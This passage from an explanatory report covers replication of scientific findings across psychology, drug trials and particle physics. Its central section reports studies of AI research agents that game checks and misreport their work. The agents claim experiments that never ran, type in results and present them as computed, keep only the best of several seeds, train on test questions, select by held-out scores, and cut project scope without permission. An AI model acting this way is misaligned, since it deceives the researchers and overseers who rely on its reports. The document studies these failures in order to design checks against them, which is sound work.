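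The same disagreements appear in the real projects. In the Open Science Collaboration's data, 36% of findings replicated when judged by statistical significance, and 39% did according to the replication teams. The new confidence interval contained the original effect in 47% of cases. When the researchers pooled the old and new data, 68% of effects were significant, but pooling assumes the original results were unbiased. Errington and colleagues found that only 18% of the original cancer effects were inside the new confidence intervals. They also found that 79% of the new effects were in the same direction as the originals, though half would be by chance if none of the effects were real.

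Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria for replication success to the SCORE papers and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Pooling the original and new results gave the highest rate, and checking whether the original effect fell inside the new study's interval gave the lowest. They suggest that pooling may be useful only when one can safely assume that the original results weren't selected for being positive, and that comparing effect sizes suits cases where the precise size matters. The rate also depends on whether papers or individual claims are counted. Judged by statistical significance, 49% of papers and 55% of claims replicated.

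A gate that requires only that a result replicate is incomplete, because it doesn't define what counts as replication. If the team chooses the criterion after seeing the new data, that choice becomes another source of false positives. For a result picked from many attempts, the best criterion is usually the size of the effect in the new data alone.

### What a failed replication shows

A replication may have failed because the original finding was false, because the replication was too small, or because it differed from the original study in a way that mattered. Researchers call such a difference a hidden moderator when it goes unrecognised. In 2016, psychologists argued over how much the last two explanations could account for the Open Science Collaboration's low success rate.

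Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, argued that the data were consistent with psychology being highly reproducible. They pointed out that some replications differed greatly from the originals. For example, one original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while its replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon.

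To estimate how many failures such differences might cause, they used the first Many Labs project, in which 36 laboratories repeated 16 studies. They treated each laboratory's result as if it were the original and found that only 65.5% of the other laboratories' results fell inside that result's 95% confidence interval. They argued that more than 34 replications should therefore fail by chance even if all 100 psychology findings were true.

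Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016) replied for the Collaboration in *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*. They said that Gilbert and colleagues were wrong to assume that, without such differences, 95% of replications would fall inside the original study's confidence interval. That interval allows for chance error in the original study but not in the replication. If both studies measure the same effect with equal precision, the new result falls inside the original interval 83% of the time. For the Collaboration's own measure and sample sizes, the expected rate was 78.5%, still far above the 47.4% it observed.

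Lakens (2016) thought the Collaboration should not have used the interval measure at all, because it has no reliable benchmark and is very easy to misinterpret.

The direction of the failures is more informative. If laboratories differ at random, the new result should be too large about as often as it is too small, which was roughly true of the comparisons between laboratories that Gilbert and colleagues made. In the Collaboration's data, however, 83% of the new effects were smaller than the originals, and only 5% of the new intervals were entirely above the original effect. The winner's curse predicts this pattern, and random differences cannot explain it.

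#### Were the replications too small?

Gilbert and colleagues also noted that 85% of the Many Labs findings replicated when the researchers pooled data from all the laboratories. The rate would have been 34% if they had judged each laboratory's replication separately, by whether its result fell inside the original interval. Anderson and colleagues replied that the Many Labs findings were a small, hand-picked set, and that a similar project, Many Labs 3, had a success rate of 30% despite its very high power.

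Low power does explain some of the failures, though. The Collaboration's replications had 92% power on average, but only if the original effect sizes were correct. A study of 70 people has about 93% power to detect a correlation of 0.40 and about 38% power to detect one of 0.20. The typical replication in SCORE had 545 participants, and even a study of that size would detect the median correlation found in the replications, 0.10, only about 65% of the time.

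*Many Labs 2* provides a better test of whether low statistical power caused most failures, because it had thousands of participants per finding and could detect very small effects. If low power were the main cause, nearly all the findings should have replicated, but 13 of the 28 did not. Of the 15 that did, 14 passed even when the p-value had to be below 0.0001.

#### Were the replications different in ways that mattered?

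The strongest evidence for hidden moderators came from the original authors' opinions of the plans for repeating their studies, which 69% of them endorsed before data collection. Gilbert and colleagues found that 59.7% of the endorsed replications succeeded, compared with 15.4% of the others. They inferred that departures from the original methods had biased the project towards failure.

Anderson and colleagues raised another possible explanation for the comparison. Authors who doubted their own finding may have been less willing to endorse an attempt to repeat it. Eighteen of the authors whom Gilbert and colleagues counted as not endorsing had never replied. Ratings of how closely each replication resembled the original had almost no correlation with success. Gilbert and colleagues gave six examples of mismatched studies, but the original authors had recommended or endorsed the changes in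 three of them, and a fourth had replicated successfully.

Anderson and colleagues proposed settling the question by revising the disputed plans and running the studies again. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) did this for ten studies whose original authors had raised concerns. Experts reviewed the revised plans before data collection, and laboratories ran both versions. The median correlation was 0.04 with the old plans and 0.05 with the revised ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Ten studies is a small sample, but these were the ones that a better plan should have helped most.

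If a finding fails overall because a hidden moderator limits it to certain people, it should still appear at some sites. *Many Labs 2* looked for this kind of variation across its 125 groups of participants. Results varied significantly between sites for 11 of the 28 findings, but most of these had large overall effects. Only one of the effects that averaged close to zero varied significantly. Results differed very little between online and laboratory participants, and they were similar in Western, industrialised countries and elsewhere.

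The effects that failed to replicate failed at nearly every site, and most of those that varied between sites were real. For staged validation, this suggests confirming a result in its original setting before putting much effort into testing it in others. A team that skips this confirmation may spend its time explaining differences between settings that are only noise. However, all the sites used the same protocol for each finding, so a flaw in it would have affected every site.

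Both sides of the 2016 dispute agreed that the Collaboration's results did not justify pessimism about psychology. Gilbert and colleagues welcomed this agreement in *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, but Anderson and colleagues had written that the results did not justify optimism either. The later projects have made hidden moderators and low power less plausible as the main explanation for the failures, at least in psychology, but they do not show that any particular finding is false.

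Replicators make mistakes too. After releasing their first results, the Brazilian researchers found errors in how they had compiled their data and had to revise the data for 26 replications. A successful replication also does not prove that the original explanation was right, because a flaw shared by both studies can produce the same result. If the new learning schedule works only because it lets the model train for longer, a second team using the same code will find the same gain and may draw the same wrong conclusion.

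### What predicts whether a finding survives

The strength of the original evidence is one of the better predictors of whether a finding will replicate. In the Open Science Collaboration's data, 20 of the 32 findings with a p-value below 0.001 replicated, or 63%. Of the other 65 positive findings, only about 15 did, or 23%, and this rate was about the same for p-values just under 0.05 as for those closer to 0.001. The agent's learning schedule had a p-value of 0.017, so it belongs with the weaker group even before we account for the 39 other changes the agent tried.

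Surprising findings replicated less often, as Ioannidis's formula would predict, since a surprising idea has a lower prior. Of the claims about a simple difference or relationship, 47% replicated, but only 22% did when the claim was about an interaction, where one factor changes the effect of another. "The schedule helps, but only on long documents" is an interaction claim. In cognitive psychology 50% of findings replicated, compared with 25% in social psychology. The expertise of the original and replication teams made little difference.

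The original sample size alone was a poor predictor of replication. Studies with more participants were, if anything, slightly less likely to replicate. One likely reason is that cognitive psychologists often measure each person many times, so they can get precise results from few people. A large sample can also mislead when an agent scores a model on thousands of test questions but trains it only once, because most of the uncertainty may come from variation between training runs.

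Researchers can often tell which findings are doubtful. *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences* describes prediction markets in which they trade contracts that pay one token if a finding replicates and nothing if it does not. The price of a contract serves as the group's estimate of the probability that the finding will replicate. Such markets correctly predicted 18 of the Camerer project's 21 outcomes, according to *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* by the Center for Open Science, which helped to run the project. Someone who guessed that every finding would replicate would have been right 13 times.

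Forecasts were less accurate in the Brazilian project, where researchers' predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the strength of the new evidence, though this was still one of the strongest of the many relationships the project examined. In the SCORE data, other indicators of credibility correlated only modestly with replication, according to an early analysis that Tyner and colleagues mention. Even the market for the *Nature* and *Science* experiments was wrong about one finding in seven. Forecasts can therefore help a team decide which results to test first, but they cannot replace the test.

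## What AI research agents make of their own early results

Replication projects usually start from a published paper, which leaves out most of the experiments behind it. With an AI research agent, researchers can also examine the earlier experiments, because the log records every command the agent ran and every result it read. Several teams have compared agents' conclusions with these logs and found that agents often call a change an improvement when it isn't one, and often describe work they did not do. The best recent agents describe their work much more accurately but still make mistakes.

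An agent's claim that the new learning schedule adds 3 points could be wrong for three different reasons:

| Failure | What happened | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented work | The agent never trained the model with the old schedule, so the comparison in its report did not take place. | Comparing the report with the logs |
| Selected result | The agent tried 40 changes and reported only the best. | Counting the attempts in the logs, then testing the winner on fresh data |
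| Over-read noise | The agent planned one comparison and reported it accurately, but the gain came from a lucky seed. | Repeating the comparison with more seeds |

Checking an agent's report against its logs and running a larger test catch different errors. If the agent has over-read noise, its report matches its logs, so comparing the two won't reveal the mistake. A larger test would expose a lucky result, but an agent that reported runs that never happened could do so again in the larger test. The logs therefore need checking at every stage, including the confirmatory test.

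### Improvements that are only noise

In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of 119 runs from three existing benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks recorded the actual results of individual experiments, so the researchers could check the agents' conclusions. In one, Prime Intellect's nanoGPT speedrun, agents try to beat a record for training a small language model quickly. In the other, Chip-Bench, agents improve a hardware design and a hidden grader scores it.

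The researchers used a language model to find the places where an agent read a result and said what it showed. The model had to quote the agent's exact words, and a program discarded any quote that was not in the log. They then checked whether each experiment had really beaten the best result so far in its run. This table covers 310 speedrun experiments and 150 from Chip-Bench:

| What the agent said about the result | Really an improvement, speedrun | Really an improvement, Chip-Bench |
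|---|---|---|
| It was an improvement | 16% | 29% |
| It was not an improvement | 1% | 20% |
| Nothing | 3% | 31% |

These agents did no better than the imaginary search over 200 changes, in which 31% of the apparent improvements were real. On Chip-Bench, a result they called an improvement was no more likely to be one than a result they said nothing about. Their verdicts were more informative on the speedrun, where almost none of the results they dismissed were real improvements, but they still claimed improvements several times more often than they achieved them. Shi and colleagues explain that the loss differs more between two training runs of the same recipe than it does after most changes to the recipe.

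The percentages are approximate. A change can improve on the version it modified without setting a new best for the run, and a new best may be partly due to luck.

False improvements also affect what an agent tries next. On the speedrun, agents modified or extended 91% of the experiments they considered improvements, compared with 20% of those they considered failures. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 (60%) built on a false improvement. Agents don't seem to have skipped checks for lack of time, at least on Chip-Bench, where the median run stopped after 19% of the time available.

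*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes similar mistakes in four attempts to have agents produce a machine-learning paper with little human help. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the experiments, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and ran the code. Three attempts failed. In one of these, the agents used a single seed, even though their instructions covered statistical validity.

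The agents also claimed successes that had not happened. One claimed to have validated its hypothesis because its method matched the baseline, but the baseline scored less than a tenth of its reported result, so matching it meant little. Trehan and Chopra traced such errors partly to the agent that evaluated the experiments, which relied on summary files from the earlier stage instead of reading the raw logs. Four attempts are too few to show how common such errors are.

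Agents can also read too much into negative results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and $3,000 in model credit. The agents came up with hypotheses much like those of the human authors, but rejected them after testing them on small datasets put together by hand or generated artificially. They presented the negative results as findings, although the tests had too little power to support them. The original authors graded the agents' work and rejected both submissions.

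The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and finished with more than half of their credit unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same problems appeared. A caveat makes a report more accurate but does not increase the experiment's power. If a result fails a gate because the sample is too small, the agent should have to collect more data.

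### Evidence that agents collect but do not use

Another experiment can correct a false conclusion only if the agent takes the result into account. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific areas. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying the unknown ions in a solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are older than the models in most of the other 2026 studies.

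For a sample of the runs, a language model labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment, and recorded which steps depended on which. The researchers could then look for patterns such as hypotheses that were never tested. In a sample of 25 runs, human experts agreed with the model's labels about as often as they agreed with each other.

| Pattern in the agent's reasoning | Share of runs |
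|---|---|
| Never changed a belief | 71% |
| Collected a result and went on without using it | 68% |
| Stated a hypothesis and did not test it | 53% |
| Changed a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| Brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

These figures measure how the agents reasoned, not how often they were wrong. Agents ignored evidence most often on tasks with a known procedure, in 82% of runs, and these included some of the tasks they performed best on. An agent following a reliable procedure may have little reason to revise its conclusions. Ignoring evidence is harder to excuse on tasks that required hypotheses, where agents did so in 60% of runs.

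Ríos-García and colleagues also tried to help the agents by starting them with steps from an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough to improve results on routine procedures, but on tasks such as identifying ions, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. Showing an agent an example of good reasoning may therefore do little to prevent false conclusions, which is a reason to put the check outside the agent.

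### Results chosen after the fact

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which take a machine-learning project from an idea to a finished paper. Both systems try several versions of an experiment and use a language model to choose which one to develop further. Developers are supposed to base this choice on training and validation scores and keep the test data for a single final measurement. In both systems, the model could see the test scores when it chose.

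To find out whether this mattered, the researchers took five versions of an experiment from each of 20 projects. The version with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score, and so on down to the worst. They then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. If the systems had ignored the test scores, they would have gone on choosing the same versions. Each percentage below comes from 200 choices:

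| Version the system chose | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best in training, with the original test scores | 78.5% | 82% |
| Best in training, with the test scores reversed | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training, with the original test scores | 1% | 0% |
| Worst in training, with the test scores reversed | 10% | 49% |

Both systems chose partly by test score, The AI Scientist v2 much more so. Data used in this way are no longer held out, and the winner's curse inflates the reported score. This can happen without any attempt to deceive, because the designers built the systems to work this way. The designers could fix it by hiding the test scores until the choice is final.

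Luo and colleagues looked for other kinds of selection and found less of it. When the systems could report either of two equally valid measures, they showed no sign of favouring the more flattering one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on the order in which the prompt listed the measures. The AI Scientist v2 leaned towards easy datasets. It picked from the easiest of five levels 47% of the time when the prompt gave the best previous score on each dataset, and 18% when the prompt left these scores out.

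An agent can also misuse the seeds that are supposed to reveal noise. The third benchmark in *Open-Endedness Bench*, PostTrainBench, gives agents ten hours to improve a small language model. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 rarely broke its rules, but in three of the four cases where they did, they trained the same recipe with several seeds and kept the run that scored best. Such an agent's logs contain many repeated runs, but its result comes only from the best one. A gate should therefore require the average over all the seeds, and the researcher should fix the number of seeds in advance.

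GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 broke the rules more often, nearly always in a different way. They looked up which test questions the model they were training had got wrong, wrote training examples to cover them, and tested the model again. This raises the score, but the score no longer measures how well the model would do on new questions.

### Work that did not take place

In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. For each paper, one of its authors proposed an unpublished direction and set the conditions the follow-up had to meet. The agents knew these conditions from the start and had the original code and data, internet access and no time limit.

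The researchers then used an AI judge to assess all 135 submissions. It checked their integrity (whether the paper gave a true account of the work), whether they were complete, and whether they met the scientist's standard. Of the 135, 114 failed on integrity. Only one submission was complete and none met the scientist's standard. These were the integrity problems, and many submissions had more than one:

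| Integrity problem | Submissions, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The agent claims to have completed work that it did not | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The agent misreports the baseline's results | 15 |
| The agent typed results into the code and presented them as computed | 2 |

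The last row is the clearest case of fabrication, and it is rare. Many of the other problems could arise because an agent lost track of what it had done or never checked. For a gate, whether the work took place matters more than what the agent intended.

In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but the script it wrote to launch the experiments included them at only one setting. The agent then wrote a program to check that every run had finished. This program took its list of runs from the launch script, so it reported "41/41" runs complete when four of the planned experiments had never started. In later reviews, the agent trusted this count and did not go back to its plan. A completeness check should take its list of runs from the original plan, because any other list may leave out planned runs.

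Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs to see how agents came to submit such work. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently, either treating a narrow check as proof that everything was done or accepting a result despite evidence against it. In 34, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement, but listed this as a limitation or carried on instead of fixing it. In 21, it cut the scope of the project without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or making an easier comparison.

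Agents sometimes reduce the scope of an experiment when it runs slowly. In one of Trehan and Chopra's attempts, training hit a time limit after 1% of the planned steps. The coding agent treated this as an error and replaced the planned method with a simpler, more familiar one. The new code would test a different hypothesis from the one in the plan.

An agent can also change the data without reporting it. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a method that had learned the true rule should have scored about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had used only part of the data in some runs and generated its own in others, and the finished papers did not always mention this.

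Such problems are hard to detect from the paper alone. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to find methodological flaws in the two systems' projects, half of which contained the flaw in question. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, no better than chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. This kind of check requires adequate records, but in *Into the Unknown*, 128 of the 135 submissions had inadequate files or records. The required items included a plan dated before the experiments and a training log for each seed.

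### Differences between agents, tasks and tools

Failure rates vary widely between agents. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, did not pass on any. A submission had to satisfy every item to pass. If 90% of the items had been enough, the three leading agents would have passed on 13, 9 and 9 papers, but the other six would still have passed on none.

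GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it may have graded its own papers more leniently. Even if its score is accurate, it failed on about a quarter of them. A paper can also describe the work truthfully and still report a result that is only noise.

Rule-breaking also varied by task. On PostTrainBench, Shi and colleagues found it in 10 of 14 runs where the goal was to improve a model's score on BFCL, which tests how well models call software functions. They found none in 15 runs where the goal was to improve a model's score on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. An agent's failure rate on one task may therefore differ from its rate on another.

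There is less agreement about the scaffold, or harness, which is the software around the model. Ríos-García and colleagues estimated that the choice of scaffold accounted for only 1.5% of the variation in success that their statistical model could explain, compared with 41.4% for the AI model's reasoning ability. But they compared just two simple scaffolds, which differed mainly in how the agent called its tools.

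Letting agents write their own programs did not reliably improve their scores in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026). The agents had to design an alloy by adjusting 40 quantities. Each measurement included random noise but the final score did not, so an agent that trusted a lucky measurement would score lower than that measurement suggested. Gemini 3.1 used the freedom to write programs to run about 159 experiments on average, and found better alloys at a higher cost. GPT-5.4 ran about 35 experiments, and often wrote small programs to vary or recheck its best candidates. Some agents wasted effort on debugging or on fitting the noise.

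A much larger experiment gives a more favourable picture. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), agents from 35 laboratories shared their papers, code and data for twelve weeks and reviewed each other's work. They also recorded which output file each of the 1.92 million figures in their papers came from. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours. These corrections may be due to the record-keeping, the reviewing or the models, two thirds of which were Claude models. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents produced rigorous research but still needed human guidance.

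Some agents are also very good at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and had a separate agent write the code, so the models only had to design experiments and interpret the results. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert on each problem to reach the same score, although the estimate is imprecise.

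The results were worse when agents had to invent a method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", describes early results from InnovationEval. This test measures whether agents can match a training technique from a recent paper they have not seen. The technique has a language model teach itself from its previous mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

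An agent can score well on this kind of test while making many false claims, because the score usually depends on its best finding. Rowstron and Chadha point out this weakness in another of their own benchmarks, in which agents try to work out the laws of an imaginary world. They count the laws an agent gets right in the best of three runs and subtract nothing for false ones. An agent that reports three real laws and two plausible but false ones can therefore score the same as one that reports only the three real laws.

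## Staged standards of evidence in medicine, physics, genetics and public policy

Human researchers, like AI agents, often have an incentive to report everything that looks promising. Several fields have responded by dividing research into stages and limiting how researchers may describe a result until it has passed the later stages. Drug regulators enforce this by law, while physicists and geneticists rely mostly on custom.

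### Drug trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug in the United States. Before applying, the company usually tests the drug on people in three phases, which the FDA's *22 Case Studies* (2017) describes:

| Phase | Typical size | What researchers test | What a good result leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80 healthy volunteers | How the body handles the drug, and whether it is too toxic for further testing | A phase 2 trial |
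| 2 | A few hundred patients | Whether the drug seems to work, at what dose, and with what short-term side effects | A phase 3 trial, if the company thinks it worthwhile |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks in people like those who will use the drug | An application for approval |

The FDA approves a drug for particular uses. In 2009 it approved Qutenza, a skin patch containing the substance that makes chillies hot, for nerve pain after shingles. Researchers also tested the patch on nerve pain caused by HIV. Most of the 12 patients in a pilot study reported much less pain, and the first of two larger trials also found a benefit, but the second did not. The FDA refused to approve the patch for that use.

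Most drug development programmes end before approval. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, analysed 10,954 programmes from 2014 to 2023, each for one drug and one disease. Of every 1,000 that started phase 1, about 473 passed it, 132 also passed phase 2, 73 passed phase 3 and 67 won approval. Phase 2 had the lowest pass rate, at 28%. Of the programmes that reached phase 3, 45% ended there, although most of those drugs had looked promising in phase 2.

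These figures don't measure how many of the drugs worked. Companies also abandon drugs with poor commercial prospects, and nobody learns how many of the abandoned drugs would have helped patients. A falling pass rate can also reflect better decisions. The rate for phase 1 fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, partly because companies now look for early signs of benefit and drop weak drugs before the expensive trials. More recently, success rates across the industry have held steady, according to IQVIA (2026), a health data company. *Six decades of evidence* puts the failure rate in human trials since the 1960s between about 80% and 91%.

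The FDA collected 22 cases in which a phase 3 trial contradicted promising phase 2 results. Fourteen of the products did not work, one had a safety problem and seven had both faults. The agency picked these cases as illustrations, so they can't show how often such reversals happen. It also had a reason to defend its own standards. BioPharma Dive noted that several critics of those standards were rumoured at the time to be candidates to lead the agency.

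### One drug from phase 2 to phase 3

One of the 22 cases was iniparib, which Sanofi developed for triple-negative breast cancer, an aggressive, hard-to-treat form. In phase 2, researchers randomly assigned 123 patients to chemotherapy with or without iniparib. The main outcome, the share of patients whose tumours shrank or stayed stable for at least six months, was 56% with iniparib and 34% without. But The Hospitalist's *Disappointing Results in Study of Iniparib for Metastatic Triple-Negative Breast Cancer* notes that the excitement was mostly about survival, which was not the main outcome. Sanofi was already preparing its application for approval when the phase 3 results arrived in January 2011.

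Phase 3 used the same drugs, doses and schedule with 519 patients. *Targeted Treatment of Metastatic Triple-Negative Breast Cancer* gives the median results of both trials:

| | Phase 2, with iniparib | Phase 2, without | Phase 3, with iniparib | Phase 3, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 12.3 months | 7.7 months | 11.8 months | 11.1 months |
| Survival without the cancer getting worse | 5.9 months | 3.6 months | 5.1 months | 4.1 months |

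The survival gain shrank from 4.6 months in phase 2 to 0.7 in phase 3. Patients on iniparib lived about as long as in phase 2, and most of the change came from the comparison group, who lived 3.4 months longer. This may have been due to chance or to a difference between the patients in the two trials. A comparison group that does badly makes a treatment look better, just as a baseline that scores low by chance does for every candidate in an agent's search.

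O'Shaughnessy, Hellerstedt and colleagues (2014), in *Phase III study of iniparib plus gemcitabine and carboplatin*, reported that the trial had failed because neither of its two main outcomes, survival and the time before the cancer got worse, met the criteria they had set beforehand. The gain in time before the cancer got worse had a p-value of 0.027, which many studies would have reported as a success. Patients in the comparison group could switch to iniparib once their cancer got worse, which might have hidden some of the drug's effect on survival but could not have hidden an effect on the time before that point.

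The researchers did find longer survival among patients who had already been treated for advanced cancer, but they called this analysis exploratory and asked for further study. Sanofi's first announcement had described the subgroup analysis as prespecified. Both descriptions may be accurate, because researchers can plan to look at a subgroup without designing the trial to test the effect in that subgroup. Calling an analysis prespecified therefore claims less than calling its result confirmed.

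Iniparib's developers designed their trials around the belief that the drug blocks PARP, an enzyme involved in repairing DNA. *BRCA 1/2-Mutation Related and Sporadic Breast and Ovarian Cancers* reports that it does not do so at the concentrations found in the body. A plausible mechanism can make a small trial more convincing than it should be, especially if nobody has checked the mechanism separately.

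### Why later phases change the measure

Phase 2 trials often measure a biomarker, such as the result of a blood test, because it changes sooner than the patient's health does. Torcetrapib, a drug meant to prevent heart attacks, raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" cholesterol in phase 2. It did so again in a phase 3 trial with over 15,000 participants, but those who took it were 25% more likely to have a major cardiac event and 58% more likely to die. A larger trial that measured only cholesterol would have estimated the drug's effect on cholesterol more precisely but missed these harms. The agent's 3-point benchmark gain could mislead in the same way if the benchmark is a poor guide to how useful the model is.

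Another of the 22 cases shows that staged trials still need accurate records. Pfizer retracted its phase 2 article on the cancer drug figitumumab after the phase 3 trials failed. The company had discovered that researchers had not confirmed tumour shrinkage in all the patients they counted as responding, and the corrected response rate was lower.

A staged system also needs someone who can require the later stage. European authorities approved the CoStar stent, a tube that holds open a blocked artery, after a small study suggested that it performed as well as its competitors. The FDA required a large trial before approval. In that trial, 11% of patients with the CoStar stent had a heart attack, died of heart disease or had the artery narrow again within eight months, compared with 6.9% of those with a rival stent.

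The FDA allows exceptions. For serious diseases with few treatments, it can approve a drug because of its effect on a biomarker that is "reasonably likely to predict" a real benefit, and it has required companies to run confirmatory studies afterwards. Patients get the drug sooner, but some take it before anyone knows whether it helps.

### What a pilot trial should test

Phase 2 trials look for signs that a treatment works, but guidelines for other pilot trials in medicine advise against testing whether a treatment works. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016) extends CONSORT, a widely used checklist for reporting randomised trials, to pilot and feasibility trials. It defines a pilot as a study that runs all or part of a planned trial on a smaller scale to find out whether the full trial can and should go ahead, and how.

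Some guidance on pilot trials recommends against formal tests of effectiveness because a pilot usually has too little power to detect a benefit. Researchers who test for a benefit anyway may abandon a good treatment or plan the next trial around an effect inflated by the winner's curse.

A pilot should instead answer practical questions, such as how many patients agree to take part and how many drop out. Under the checklist, researchers should put "pilot" or "feasibility" in the title and report any criteria they set beforehand for deciding whether to run the main trial, run it with changes or stop. For the learning schedule, a pilot would check that training runs finish properly and measure how much scores vary between runs, so that the researcher knows how many runs the real test needs.

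An agent searching through 40 changes can't fully follow this advice, because it has to choose among them. Its search is more like a phase 2 trial, which the extension doesn't directly cover.

Compliance with the checklist depends largely on journals. *Introducing the CONSORT extension to pilot trials* reports that most journals had no policy on pilot studies. Published pilots overemphasized hypothesis tests, and some researchers with no clear plan for a main trial called their study a "pilot" only because it was small.

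### "Evidence" and "discovery" in particle physics

Particle physicists measure the strength of a result in standard deviations, written σ. If there were no real effect, chance would produce a 3σ excess at a given place about once in 740 tries, and a 5σ excess about once in 3.5 million. By custom, physicists call a 3σ result "evidence" and reserve "observation" or "discovery" for 5σ. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (Lyons, 2013) notes that journals are very reluctant to print "discovery" in a title, abstract or conclusion for a result below 5σ.

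*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) traces the 5σ threshold to the 1960s, when physicists looked for new particles as bumps in histograms. In 1968 the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that the field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, chance alone would create more than 100 bumps of 3σ and about three of 4σ every year, but one of 5σ only about every 35 years. Rosenfeld wrote that, for experimenters, anything below about 5σ was "only a call for a repeat of the experiment".

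A program from that period, called GAME, tested how well physicists could tell a real bump from noise. It mixed a researcher's histogram with a hundred others simulated from a smooth curve. The first researcher to use it judged two of the simulated histograms significant and dismissed the rest, including the real one. A team could test an AI research agent the same way, by mixing its real results with simulated ones in which no change had any effect.

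#### Correcting for the places searched

Physicists can now calculate how much a search inflates the significance of its best result, which they call the look-elsewhere effect. The local p-value treats a bump as if nobody had looked anywhere else. The global p-value is the probability that noise would produce a bump at least as strong anywhere in the search. For n independent comparisons:

global p-value = 1 − (1 − local p-value)ⁿ

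The agent's learning schedule had a local p-value of 0.017. If all 40 changes were useless, at least one would do this well about 50% of the time.

In a particle search, results at neighbouring masses are not independent, so this formula doesn't apply. Physicists instead simulate data with no new particle, run the whole search on each simulated dataset, and count how often it finds something as strong as the real result. A 5σ result would take about 10 million simulations, so physicists often run about 100, count how often the results rise above a low threshold, and extrapolate to the high one.

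ATLAS, one of the two experiments at the CERN laboratory that discovered the Higgs boson, reported a local significance of 5.9σ. Correcting for the full range of masses searched made the p-value about 100 times as large and reduced the significance to 5.1σ.

The size of the correction for the look-elsewhere effect depends on which searches are counted. A student might count those in a single analysis, the head of an experiment those in all of its analyses, and the director of a laboratory those in every experiment there. Physicists usually correct only for the range that the published analysis searched, and rely on the high 5σ threshold to cover everything else. Grosso and colleagues want researchers to state which range they corrected for and to apply the threshold after the correction. An AI agent's log makes it easy to count the searches in one analysis, but other agents may have run similar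 searches that are not in the log.

#### The 750 GeV excess

In 2015 ATLAS and CMS, the two experiments that discovered the Higgs boson, both saw more pairs of photons than expected at an energy of about 750 GeV, a possible sign of a new particle. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) gives the significance as 3.9σ for ATLAS and 3.4σ for CMS. At a mass chosen in advance, noise would produce an excess as large as the ATLAS one about once in 21,000 tries, and one as large as the CMS one about once in 3,000.

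The two teams had separate detectors and found an excess in about the same place, so many fields might have accepted the result as replicated. But neither excess reached 5σ, and both disappeared in 2016 when the experiments collected more data. Physicists had taken the excesses seriously, but because their custom was to wait for 5σ before claiming a discovery, nobody had to withdraw one.

Some physicists criticize the custom. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) objects to a "one-size-fits-all" threshold, because a more surprising claim should need stronger evidence. Physicists already allow for this to some extent, often accepting 3σ as evidence for a process that established theory predicts. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) also supports a high threshold because researchers may have underestimated their errors. If the true noise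 is twice what they think, a result that looks like 5σ is really 2.5σ.

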